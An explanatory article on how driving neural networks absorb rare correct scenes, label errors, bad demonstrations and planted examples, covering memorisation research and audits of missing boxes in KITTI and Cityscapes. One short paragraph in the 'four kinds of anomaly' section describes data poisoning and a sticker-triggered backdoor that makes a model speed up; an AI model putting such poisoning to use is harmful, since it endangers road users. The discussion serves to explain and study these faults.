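# How rare anomalies in training data are learned as normal behaviour by autonomous driving models

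## How driving models learn from recorded and labelled driving

An autonomous driving model is one or more neural networks that use data from a vehicle's cameras and other sensors to decide where the vehicle should go. The model learns most of its behaviour from recordings of real driving. Engineers give each recording a label, which is the output they want from the model, such as a box around a pedestrian or the path the human driver took. They then adjust the model until its outputs are close to the labels. An input and its label together are called a training example.

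Some of these examples are wrong, such as a pedestrian with no bounding box or a recording of a driver running a red light. Others are correct but very unusual, such as a flock of birds filling the lane in a single recording. Ordinary training has no built-in way to tell the two kinds apart, so a model can learn a mistake as normal behaviour or fail to learn a correct response that appeared only once or twice. Both faults are easy to miss because routine driving makes up nearly all of the data.

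### Two designs and their labels

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate parts, called a modular pipeline. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual order. Perception finds and classifies objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Prediction forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

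Each trained part of the pipeline has its own labels. In perception, the label is a box and a class name such as "cyclist". In prediction, it is the path another road user went on to take, which is found in the rest of the recording. Older systems largely used hand-written rules for planning, but when developers train a planner, its label is the path of the vehicle that made the recording.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or into controls. Its main label is the path the recorded driver took. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, which they trained at the chip maker Qualcomm. In each training example, the input is five front-camera frames covering about half a second, the car's recent motion and its route. The label is a list of 50 small displacements, one for each tenth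 of a second, that trace the car's path over the following five seconds.

End-to-end driving models often still learn from labelled boxes and class names. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end if its training is aimed at a final driving action or path, even when the network also learns to detect objects and map lanes. Such a model can absorb errors from both the labels and the recorded driving, such as a missing box or a driver's bad decision. Guan and colleagues add that a failure in a unified model can be harder to trace than one in a modular stack, where engineers can inspect the output of each part.

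Commercial systems have moved in this direction. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network.

### Where the labels come from

People draw many of the boxes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how this was done for nuScenes, a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Annotators labelled two frames per second of driving, giving each object one of 23 classes and a box with a position, size and heading. Interpolating between boxes reduced the manual work. The contractor, Scale AI, ran several rounds of quality checks that it did not document. The nuScenes team then ran its own checks and found several objects without boxes by rendering each scene as a video with the boxes drawn in.

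Boxes can also be in the wrong place. As a lidar scans its surroundings, it records different objects, and different parts of a moving object, at slightly different times. Annotation that ignores these time differences puts a moving object's box where the object no longer is. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is the first work to report such errors in public datasets. It found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with fast-moving objects the worst affected.

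Labels can also come from another model. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) describes a procedure in which a trained detector runs over unannotated recordings, software pools each object's lidar points across many frames, and the resulting boxes become labels. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but less reliable for distant objects, which return few laser points and fill few pixels. A network trained on these labels also learns the detector's mistakes.

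Traffic light data can have large gaps. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 530,000 short driving scenarios, includes signal states that computer vision read from camera images. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of those states were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras capture only the lights that face its approach. Other states were wrong. In one scenario, the data show a red left-turn signal while several waiting cars set off across the stop line.

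The third source is the driver, whose recorded actions serve as labels, so nobody has to draw them. Training a model to reproduce these actions is called imitation learning. Guan and colleagues report that it remains the dominant way to train end-to-end models, but they point out that a recorded path is one person's response to one sequence of events and may not be the best one. If the driver followed too closely or turned illegally, the file stores that path in the same format as any other.

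Many developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes such as avoiding a collision. Nebot and Berrio Perez present this stage as the remedy for imitation learning's tendency to reproduce human habits and its weakness in rare situations, though they note that it depends on well-designed rewards and realistic simulation.

### Training as the lowering of an average

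Training needs a number that measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. This number is the loss. Write z<sub>i</sub> for one training example, θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>; θ) for the loss on that example. With n examples in all, training searches for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

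*PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this average to driving demonstrations, where each z<sub>i</sub> consists of a history of observations and a reference path. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for robots, gives the same expression in general form.

The computer searches in a great many small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, works out for each one which change in θ would reduce its loss (the gradient), averages these changes and moves θ in the resulting direction.

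The formula gives every example the same weight, 1/n. It has no term for whether the label is correct, whether the driver obeyed the law, or how often such a scene occurs.

Rare events carry little total weight in training. In an illustration from Sudhakar and colleagues, hard braking makes up 2% of frames and contributes a correspondingly small part of the gradient, although failing to brake is far more dangerous than cruising slightly imperfectly. But an individual example that the model fits badly has a high loss, and with many common loss functions it changes the parameters more than an example the model already fits well. This is true both for a strange scene with a correct label and for a scene with a false label. A large enough network may end up memorising the example, so that it gives the label only because that example was in its training data.

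Developers can weight some frames more heavily in training. Sudhakar and colleagues multiply the loss on frames with braking or pulling away by a factor of up to 15, then rescale to keep the overall loss the same size. If 2% of frames involved hard braking and all received the full factor, their share of the total weight would rise to about 23%. Combined with extra training on traffic-light and stop-line states, the method slightly reduced the rate at which planned paths overshot the stop line at a red light, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

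The reweighting also takes its weights from the recorded motion alone, a limit that matters more for anomalies. One test, for instance, is whether the car slowed by more than 3 metres per second squared at any step. A driver who brakes for a child and a driver who brakes because he looked up from his phone too late can both pass that test, so emphasising rare events also emphasises rare mistakes. Xu, Guo and colleagues make the related point that when data is selected by difficulty, a hard example may do harm if its label is poor, while an ordinary one may correct a serious weakness in the model.

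### Four kinds of anomaly

In research on autonomous driving, "anomaly" usually refers to an odd scene on the road. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, uses the word interchangeably with "corner case" and excludes deliberate attacks. For training data, the word needs a wider meaning. Here it means a training example that differs from nearly all the others because its scene is rare or its label is wrong. A label also counts as wrong if it accurately records driving that nobody should copy. It helps to distinguish four kinds of anomaly.

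A rare correct example shows an uncommon scene with the right label. Suppose a scooter falls into the road and the driver steers partly onto the verge to avoid it. Leaving the road is almost always an error, but here it is the proper response. The model has to learn from this example because a similar obstacle will appear again, and the usual response of staying in the lane would cause a crash.

An example is mislabelled if, for instance, it shows a pedestrian at a crossing and the annotator has drawn no box around her. Detecting her then increases the model's loss, so each training step on that example moves the model slightly towards treating similar-looking people in similar places as background.

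The recording of a bad demonstration may be accurate. When a driver runs a red light, for example, the cameras capture the light and the stored path matches what the car did. Checking the labelled boxes against the images would not reveal the mistake, because only the driver's conduct is wrong.

A planted example is one that somebody adds to the training data to do harm. Adding such examples is called data poisoning. An attacker might add recordings that pair a certain sticker on the lorry ahead with a path that speeds up. If the harm appears only when the chosen cue is present, the attack is a backdoor and the cue is its trigger.

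The last three must not shape the model's behaviour, since each pairs a real scene with an answer that no one would want. Yet in training, all four can appear as a few examples that disagree with the rest. A filter that discards such examples will remove the scooter along with the missing pedestrian.

Even people who can inspect the data can confuse label errors with bad demonstrations. Yan and colleagues estimated that 15.7% of the relevant vehicle movements in the original Waymo motion data appeared to run a red light. After they filled in and corrected the signal states, the figure fell to 2.9%, which suggests that most of the apparent offences were label errors. However, their method infers the state of a light partly from how the cars move, and it is designed to produce a result in which most vehicles do not run a red light. The fall is therefore partly a product of the method, which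 could in principle relabel a real offence as a lawful crossing.

### The long tail and the two ways of testing

The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a real part of driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it by searching 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for construction closures, debris, animals, erratic cyclists and similar events. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. This figure depends on Waymo's categories and on where its vehicles drive, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

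Such a small share barely changes an average, in training or in testing. Open-loop evaluation, which is inexpensive and easy to repeat, adds another problem because it treats one recorded path as the only right answer. The model plans a path from recorded data without driving, and a program compares the plan with the path the driver took, commonly by the mean distance between the two. If the driver did something illegal, the model scores best by planning to do the same. Waymo's researchers tried to reduce this dependence on the recorded path by having trained raters score several possible paths for safety, legality and other qualities. Across 19 submitted models, they found only a weak relation between low distance error and a high score from this method.

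In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in simulation or on the road, so its errors change what it meets next. A small drift can carry the car into positions that its training data hardly cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced an early closed-loop benchmark based on real recordings and criticised open-loop tests for ignoring how other road users respond. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that in a later public competition run by NuPlan's developers, most entries did well in open-loop tests, but scores fell significantly once the planners had to drive. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) cites earlier work in which more imitation data kept improving open-loop results while closed-loop gains levelled off. Closed-loop testing also has drawbacks, because simulators are expensive to run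 and differ from real roads.

Neither test shows why a model fails. Linking a failure to an anomaly in the training data requires evidence that the anomaly was there and a measurement of its effect on the model, for instance by training a second model without it and comparing the two. Researchers who insert the bad examples themselves can provide both. An audit of a dataset can show that errors exist, but it provides little evidence of their effect unless someone also retrains a model on corrected labels. After an incident on the road, outsiders rarely see the training data, and the incident alone does not show whether the cause was a bad example, a lack of good ones, a sensor fault or an error in hand-written code.

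## Experiments on how neural networks fit rare and wrong examples

Large neural networks usually fit nearly all of their training data, including bad labels and other exceptions to the general pattern, and still perform well on new data. Traditional machine learning theory led engineers to expect something different. Fitting exceptions makes a model more complex, so if they limited its complexity, they could expect it to learn the pattern and ignore the exceptions.

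Since 2016, researchers have studied how neural networks fit rare and wrong examples by corrupting a known share of the labels in a dataset and training networks on the result. Most of these experiments used photographs or handwritten digits, so their percentages do not transfer to driving. But driving models are trained by the same process, which lowers an average loss.

### Networks that fit random labels

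In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. Two similar cats might now be labelled "truck" and "frog", so nothing in a picture could predict its label. The researchers then trained ordinary image networks without changing any settings. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training images, but it was right on only 9.78% of new images, no better than guessing.

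The same network also scored 100% on the training images when it was trained on the true labels, and it scored about 86% on new images. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

The result largely held on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, where a network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels. It still reproduced about 90% when trained with regularisation, a group of techniques that normally discourage a model from fitting quirks in its training data.

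In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels and varied that fraction from none to all. This is closer to real driving data, which are mostly correct. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and their error on new images rose steadily with the fraction of random labels. The networks had learned whatever pattern remained while also fitting the bad labels. Researchers still debate how networks do both, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) begins with the puzzle these results pose.

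### Common patterns before wrong labels

Experiments with purely random labels show what a network can fit, but not how it learns from data that contain patterns. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn patterns before they fit random labels. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the network's predictions still disagreed with many of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones.

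*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed the same process in simple networks. With 20% of the labels corrupted, after five passes through the training data the network gave the true answer for 96.3% of the corrupted examples, even though it was being trained on the false one. With 80% corrupted, the figure was 82.8%. The network began memorising the false labels after about 10 to 12 passes, and memorisation was half complete after 18 to 23. By 200 passes, it gave the false label for 96% to 98% of the corrupted examples. Accuracy on new data had peaked between the third and sixth passes.

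*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains why networks learn correctly labelled examples before randomly mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled examples of one class share features and require similar changes to the network, so their gradients reinforce one another. The gradients of randomly mislabelled examples conflict and largely cancel out early in training.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small network trained on artificial data learns the correctly labelled examples before it fits wrong labels. Each input has one part that depends on its class and another that is random and unique to the example. In the first stage, the network learns the class part and assigns even the mislabelled examples to their true classes. As the loss on the correctly labelled examples shrinks, the unique parts start to drive the updates, and the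 network uses them to fit some of the false labels. The proof covers labels that flip at random with a probability below one half.

Both papers make a case for stopping training early, but networks do not always fit right labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that in arithmetic tasks the network fitted wrong labels first, and that the gap widened when fewer labels were wrong. A small network trained on MNIST showed the same order early in training. These experiments used the entire dataset at every training step, whereas large models normally train on small batches, so the exception may matter little for driving models. It does show that the order depends on the training procedure.

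### Why a rare wrong example has so much pull

Suppose a model chooses between stopping and going, and outputs the probability p of going. The usual loss is −log p if the recorded driver went and −log(1 − p) if the driver stopped. Each clip pushes the model's score for going (the number it converts into p) by the gap between the output and the recording. A "go" clip pushes the score up by 1 − p, and a "stop" clip pushes it down by p.

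At the start of training, p, the probability the model gives the recorded action, is near 0.5 for every clip, so all clips push about equally hard. Nearly all clips show common scenes, so these scenes determine what the model learns first. Once p reaches 0.999 in ordinary scenes, each ordinary clip pushes with a force of only 0.001, while a clip with a p of 0.01 pushes with a force of 0.99. Ten such clips then push about as hard as 10,000 ordinary ones.

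Whether the model learns an odd clip's label depends on the other clips in the training data. If the network can tell the odd clip from the rest, perhaps by an orange jacket or an unusual junction, it can change its output there and leave its output in ordinary scenes almost unchanged. Only similar clips with the opposite label make the odd label harder to learn, so the network learns it easily when there are few or none of them. When there are thousands, any change towards the odd label immediately raises the loss on those clips, and the network can fit the odd clip only by using a detail unique to it.

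### Why rare scenes require memorisation

Stopping early, before the network fits the odd examples, would avoid many false labels. It would also lose rare correct examples, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this loss can be large. He began with a precise definition of memorisation, which compares models trained with and without one example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{a model trained with } i \text{ gives its label}] - \Pr[\text{a model trained without } i \text{ gives its label}]$$

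A value near 1 means the model has memorised the label. A value near 0 means the model could have predicted the label from the other examples, or that it fails to predict the label even when trained on the example.

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as types of scene, whose frequencies have a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, many groups then appear exactly once. Some have a true frequency of around 1/n and will probably appear again in a comparable amount of driving, while others are so rare that they will hardly ever return. A single example does not show which kind of group it comes from. Because the more frequent of these groups together make up a significant share of the data, the best policy is to memorise every one-off example, including those that turn out to be useless.

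He also put a price on failing to do so:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times N_1$$

Here N<sub>1</sub> is the expected number of one-off examples that the model does not fit, and τ<sub>1</sub> is the average true frequency of a group that appeared exactly once. In a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs. Not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points of error. The best achievable error with ten classes is about 15%.

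The argument also applies to false labels. If a one-off example has a label that is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is still to memorise it, even though the learner will sometimes memorise a mistake this way. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a group with many others, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the false one is unnecessary and can do harm.

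Arpit and colleagues had concluded that memorisation is not needed. In their experiments, dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made it harder for networks to fit random labels without lowering their accuracy on real images. Feldman replied that nearly all of the regularised networks still fitted the real training images almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on new ones, so by his definition they were still memorising a good deal.

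His theory assumes a particular distribution of frequencies, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested it on real data in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Each network was trained on a random 70% of the training images, so for every image they could compare networks trained with it and without it. About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The images with the highest values were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

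They then searched for single training images that improved accuracy on particular test images. In CIFAR-100, they linked 888 test images to memorised training images. Without those training images, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for almost all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images depended strongly on just one training image. Some of the strongest links joined near-duplicate photographs, which made the benefit look larger than it would be on new images. But more than 80% of the links were weaker and mostly joined different pictures that looked alike.

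The search covered only training images that helped. A mislabelled image should affect similar images through the same mechanism, and in a driving model a single bad recording could in principle determine what the car does in the few scenes that closely resemble it.

Later work has mostly supported the link between rarity and memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained on a version of ImageNet with images deliberately removed from some classes. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images when a penalty stopped it from memorising. In larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning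 via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites evidence for the link from both images and language. It also warns that memorising errors can degrade a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the long tail by how atypical an example is, so it includes an oddly drawn 3 even though the digit 3 is common. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier evidence that unusual but valid examples behave differently from mislabelled ones during training, though using this difference to clean a real dataset is a separate problem. The evidence qualifies Feldman's claim that the two look alike, which is about what can be learned from seeing an example once.

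### The share of wrong examples within a situation

Many rare driving situations occur dozens or hundreds of times in a dataset, and some of the recordings show the wrong response. Whether a model learns that response then depends mainly on the fraction of similar examples that show it.

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000,000 clips, of which 200 show a road worker holding up a stop sign. The driver stops in 160 of them and drives through in the other 40. The 40 wrong clips are 0.004% of the dataset but 20% of the clips showing this situation.

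Suppose the model can distinguish these 200 clips from other scenes but treats them all alike, giving the same probability p of going. With m clips of the situation, k of them wrong, and n clips in the whole dataset, the situation contributes this much to the average loss:

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\left[k\log p + (m-k)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The loss is lowest where the upward push from the wrong clips equals the downward push from the right ones:

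$$k(1-p) = (m-k)\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{k}{m} = \frac{40}{200} = 0.2$$

The size of the dataset, n, has dropped out. Another million clips of motorway driving would leave the answer at 20%.

If 40 of 200 recorded clips wrongly show a driver going past a road worker instead of stopping, the effect on the car depends on what the model predicts. A model that outputs probabilities learns a 20% chance of going, and if the software picks its action at random according to those probabilities, the car drives past one road worker in five. A model that predicts a single speed by minimising squared error learns the average of the recorded speeds. If the drivers who stopped are recorded at 0 m/s and the others at 10 m/s, that average is (160 × 0 + 40 × 10) / 200 = 2 m/s, so the car moves towards the worker at about walking pace, which none of the recorded drivers did. A model that always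 picks the most likely action stops every time, and the wrong clips appear to have done no damage.

Correct clips may no longer outweigh wrong ones if the wrong ones are concentrated in one situation. If 50 of the 200 clips were recorded at night and included all 40 wrong ones, perhaps because drivers saw the sign too late, then 80% of the night examples would be wrong once the network separated night from day. By contrast, 40 clips in which the driver travels 10 m/s too fast, scattered over 500,000 clips of ordinary car-following, would make up only 0.008% of the examples.

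| Where the 40 wrong clips are | Wrong share | Model that averages speed | Model that picks the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 200 road-worker clips | 20% | 2 m/s where it should stop | Stops |
| Among 50 road-worker clips at night | 80% | 8 m/s where it should stop | Goes through |
| Among 500,000 clips of car-following | 0.008% | 0.0008 m/s too fast | Follows at the right speed |

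In the night case, all 150 daytime clips show a driver stopping, so the model would pass any test held in daylight. Longer training could make the model worse. Before it learns to distinguish night from day, clips of drivers not stopping would make up only 20% of the examples it treats as alike, so it would stop in both conditions. After it learns the distinction, it would still stop by day but drive through at night.

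Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, observed a similar effect in real networks. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into two classes, animals and objects, and labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. They then trained a network until it fitted every training label and tested it on new images. It classified roughly 30% of the new cats as objects, even though no training label identified an image as a cat. The mislabelling had little effect on how it classified other animals.

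A model that picks the most likely label would have labelled nearly all the cats correctly, since 70% of them had the right label in the training data, but this network did not. In a related experiment, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels in one class from 0 to 100%. The error rate on new images rose roughly in step with that share, whereas the error rate of a model that picks the most likely label would have jumped from near zero to near 100% once the share passed one half. A network trained to fit every clip might therefore drive past about one road worker in five, even if its software always chose the highest-scoring action.

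The effect did not appear in a weaker network that could barely tell cats from dogs, or when the researchers stopped training early. A driving model would have to be good enough to recognise the situation, and trained for long enough to fit the wrong clips, before it reproduced their proportion in the data so closely.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the scene

The strongest evidence that networks can withstand bad labels comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of new MNIST digits. With 10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%. With five, the right ImageNet category was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time.

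These figures differ from the steady decline that Zhang and colleagues found, partly because they replaced correct labels, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of correct examples constant and found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding noisy ones.

The other reason is that random errors are spread evenly across the digits. If pictures of a 3 have 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels are "3" and about 10 are each of the other nine digits, so the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. When training averages the gradients over a batch, the gradients towards the nine wrong digits roughly cancel, leaving a weak gradient towards "3". Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch and found that added noise no longer reduced accuracy, because it shrank the gradient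 without changing its direction.

Another experiment used errors that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. The model performed about as well as it did with purely random errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Similarly, in the road-worker example, a model that picks the most likely action is safe when 20% of the examples are wrong, because the right action is still the most common, but fails when 80% are wrong.

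This kind of robustness also requires many correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. These numbers can't be used as thresholds for driving, which is a different task, but rare driving situations by definition have few correct examples.

In all of these tests, the wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the individual image. Every picture of a 3 had the same chance of a false label, whether it was neat or barely legible. Researchers call this class-dependent noise. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the individual input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely than a clear one to receive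 the wrong diagnosis.

Most errors in driving data are probably of this second kind. Drivers miss signs more often in the dark than in daylight, and annotators overlook pedestrians who are small, distant or partly hidden. Such errors recur in similar scenes and bias the model in the same direction. In the invented night clips, 40 wrong examples train the model to go, and only 10 correct ones counter them. The gradients from the wrong examples add up just as those of a correct pattern do, so larger batches and the tendency to learn common patterns first offer little protection. The network may even learn the mistake relatively early, as a small pattern in its own right.

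*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares the two kinds of noise by corrupting the labels of the same data ten times, using networks of linked items rather than images. Class-dependent noise spread the errors evenly over the items in a class, while instance-dependent noise repeatedly mislabelled the same items. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates instance-dependent errors by degrading images. As grainy noise increases in one photograph of a bird, the picture starts to look like a frog among plants, and "frog" becomes the typical wrong label. Darkness and rain could have a similar effect on road scenes, though the benchmark does not include driving.

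A low error rate across a whole dataset is therefore weak reassurance. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* requires labels to remain informative for each input, not just to agree with the truth on average. A model that picks the likelier of two actions has the stricter requirement that fewer than half of the labels be wrong in each situation it can distinguish. Rolnick and colleagues also excluded deliberate corruption, in which an attacker can place wrong examples where correct ones are scarce.

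Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Ten times as much driving on the same roads, by similar drivers, would yield about 400 wrong clips out of 500 recorded at night, and the most likely action would still be to go through.

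## Road users left unlabelled in KITTI, Cityscapes and other datasets

Public driving datasets leave many visible road users without a bounding box. In 2020, the computer-vision company Roboflow checked 15,000 street images published by the online school Udacity and found labelling problems in 4,986 of them, about a third. Later audits cover datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors (models that find and classify objects). These audits count individual objects instead of images, which gives a better idea of what a model learns from.

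In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four widely used datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. When they counted every object, however small, missing boxes were the most common labelling error in all four datasets.

### How the relabelling worked

The team paid crowd workers for 5,000 hours and split the job into small tasks. First, three workers in turn searched each image for one class at a time, such as cyclists, and put a point on every example that nobody had marked yet. Their instructions told them to mark doubtful cases too, because it was easier to reject a false mark later than to recover a missed object. Next, one worker drew a tight box around the object at each point, and another checked it.

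At least 11 workers then independently chose a class for each box or answered that they could not tell. If 9 of the 11 chose "pedestrian", the box received a soft label, meaning a probability of about 0.82 that it showed a pedestrian. Ambiguous objects went back for further rounds of 11 answers. Finally, experts removed duplicate boxes, and software corrected for the workers' tendency to agree with whatever class the question suggested.

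Workers relabelled the 500 Cityscapes validation images from scratch, but in the 2,975 training images they kept the original boxes and only added missing ones. The audit therefore probably undercounts misplaced boxes and wrong classes in the training images.

The new labels are also incomplete. Experts searched 600 KITTI images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images for every visible object. The original labels left out 41.5% of these objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, and the new ones still left out 11.6% and 3.8%. The crowd workers also failed to reproduce 849 of KITTI's original boxes, 594 of which experts judged to be valid.

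### Loose and strict counts

Relabelling raised the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 5.1% in Cityscapes, from 62,649 to 65,856. Many of the additions are tiny or debatable, so Penquitt and colleagues counted the errors in two ways. The loose count includes every object whose class had a probability of at least 0.5, while the strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8.

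Both counts depend on how much each new box overlaps the original ones. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A new box counts as missing if no original box overlaps it by more than 10%, and as misplaced if its largest overlap with an original box is between 10% and 50%.

| Dataset and count | Missing box | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, loose | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
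| KITTI, strict | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, loose | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes, strict | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The percentages are relative to the number of original labels, so 57.4% means about 57 missing boxes for every 100 existing ones, not that more than half of all objects lacked a box.

On the loose count, KITTI's rate of missing boxes is almost seven times that of Cityscapes, but on the strict count Cityscapes has the higher rate. Even the strict comparison is rough, because an object's height in pixels depends on the camera as well as on the object's distance. On the strict count, misplaced boxes also become the main type of error in KITTI, outnumbering missing ones by more than two to one.

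KITTI's "don't care" regions inflate both counts of its missing boxes. The dataset's creators used this marker for areas containing objects they had chosen not to label, so a missing box there is not a mistake. Excluding these regions reduces the loose count from 22,710 to 6,650 (16.8% of the original labels) and the strict count from 961 to 397 (1.0%).

The 1.0% and 16.8% figures are a fairer measure of the annotators' work. The larger figures are closer to what a model is trained on if the developer's training software does not skip the regions, because every person and car inside them then becomes an example of background.

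In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They reported that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This figure covers people at least 25 pixels tall, outside the "don't care" regions, whom the workers identified as pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.8. The team found 97 such people with no box and 109 with a badly fitting one, and divided the total of 206 by 206 + 896. When they removed the limits on size and region and lowered the probability threshold to 0.5, the rate rose to 49%.

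Pedestrians with no box therefore make up slightly less than half of the errors behind the 18%. The two types overlap, though, because some of the "badly fitting" boxes belonged to a labelled person standing next to an overlooked one. The researchers also found 85 original boxes that contained no pedestrian.

### Which road users are missing

Size has the clearest effect on which road users are left unlabelled. Of the 6,650 boxes missing outside KITTI's "don't care" regions on the loose count, 72% belong to objects less than 25 pixels tall and 92% to objects less than 40 pixels tall. Height in pixels is a rough stand-in for distance, so most of these road users were probably far away. Small objects make up a smaller share in Cityscapes, where 47% of the missing boxes belong to objects at least 40 pixels tall.

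Penquitt and colleagues say most of the added objects were small, partly hidden by other objects or densely packed. The number of labelled bicycles in Cityscapes rose by 44%, far more than for any other class, and rows of parked bicycles are easy to label incompletely. The true gap is smaller because some of these bicycles already had a shared group label in the original data, and the audit did not count group labels.

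The omissions in KITTI affect vehicles and people to a similar degree. Labels for cars rose by 63% and for pedestrians by 64%. The largest relative increase was for seated people, from 222 to 1,030. KITTI has no explicit labelling policy, so the team wrote its own after inspecting the dataset. Part of this increase may therefore reflect a different definition of a seated person. But if people seated at the roadside are labelled less consistently than people walking, a detector has fewer correct examples of them to learn from.

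The evidence on darkness is indirect. In the pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that workers disagreed most about people who were distant, poorly lit or partly hidden in a crowd. Annotators probably overlook such people more often, but disagreement among workers does not show how often they are left unlabelled. The class counts also do not separate people by age, build or skin colour.

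### How a missing box lowers the detector's confidence

A typical detector examines many candidate regions of an image. During training, software marks a region as an object if it overlaps a labelled box by more than half, and as background otherwise. A region drawn tightly around an unlabelled pedestrian therefore counts as background, just like empty road.

Let p be the detector's confidence that a region contains a pedestrian. With the usual loss function, the loss for a region containing a pedestrian is −ln p if the pedestrian is labelled and −ln(1 − p) if not. Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.9 to a woman half hidden behind a parked van. The loss is 0.11 if she is labelled and 2.30, about 20 times as large, if she is not. In the unlabelled case, the next training step lowers the detector's confidence for anyone who looks like her.

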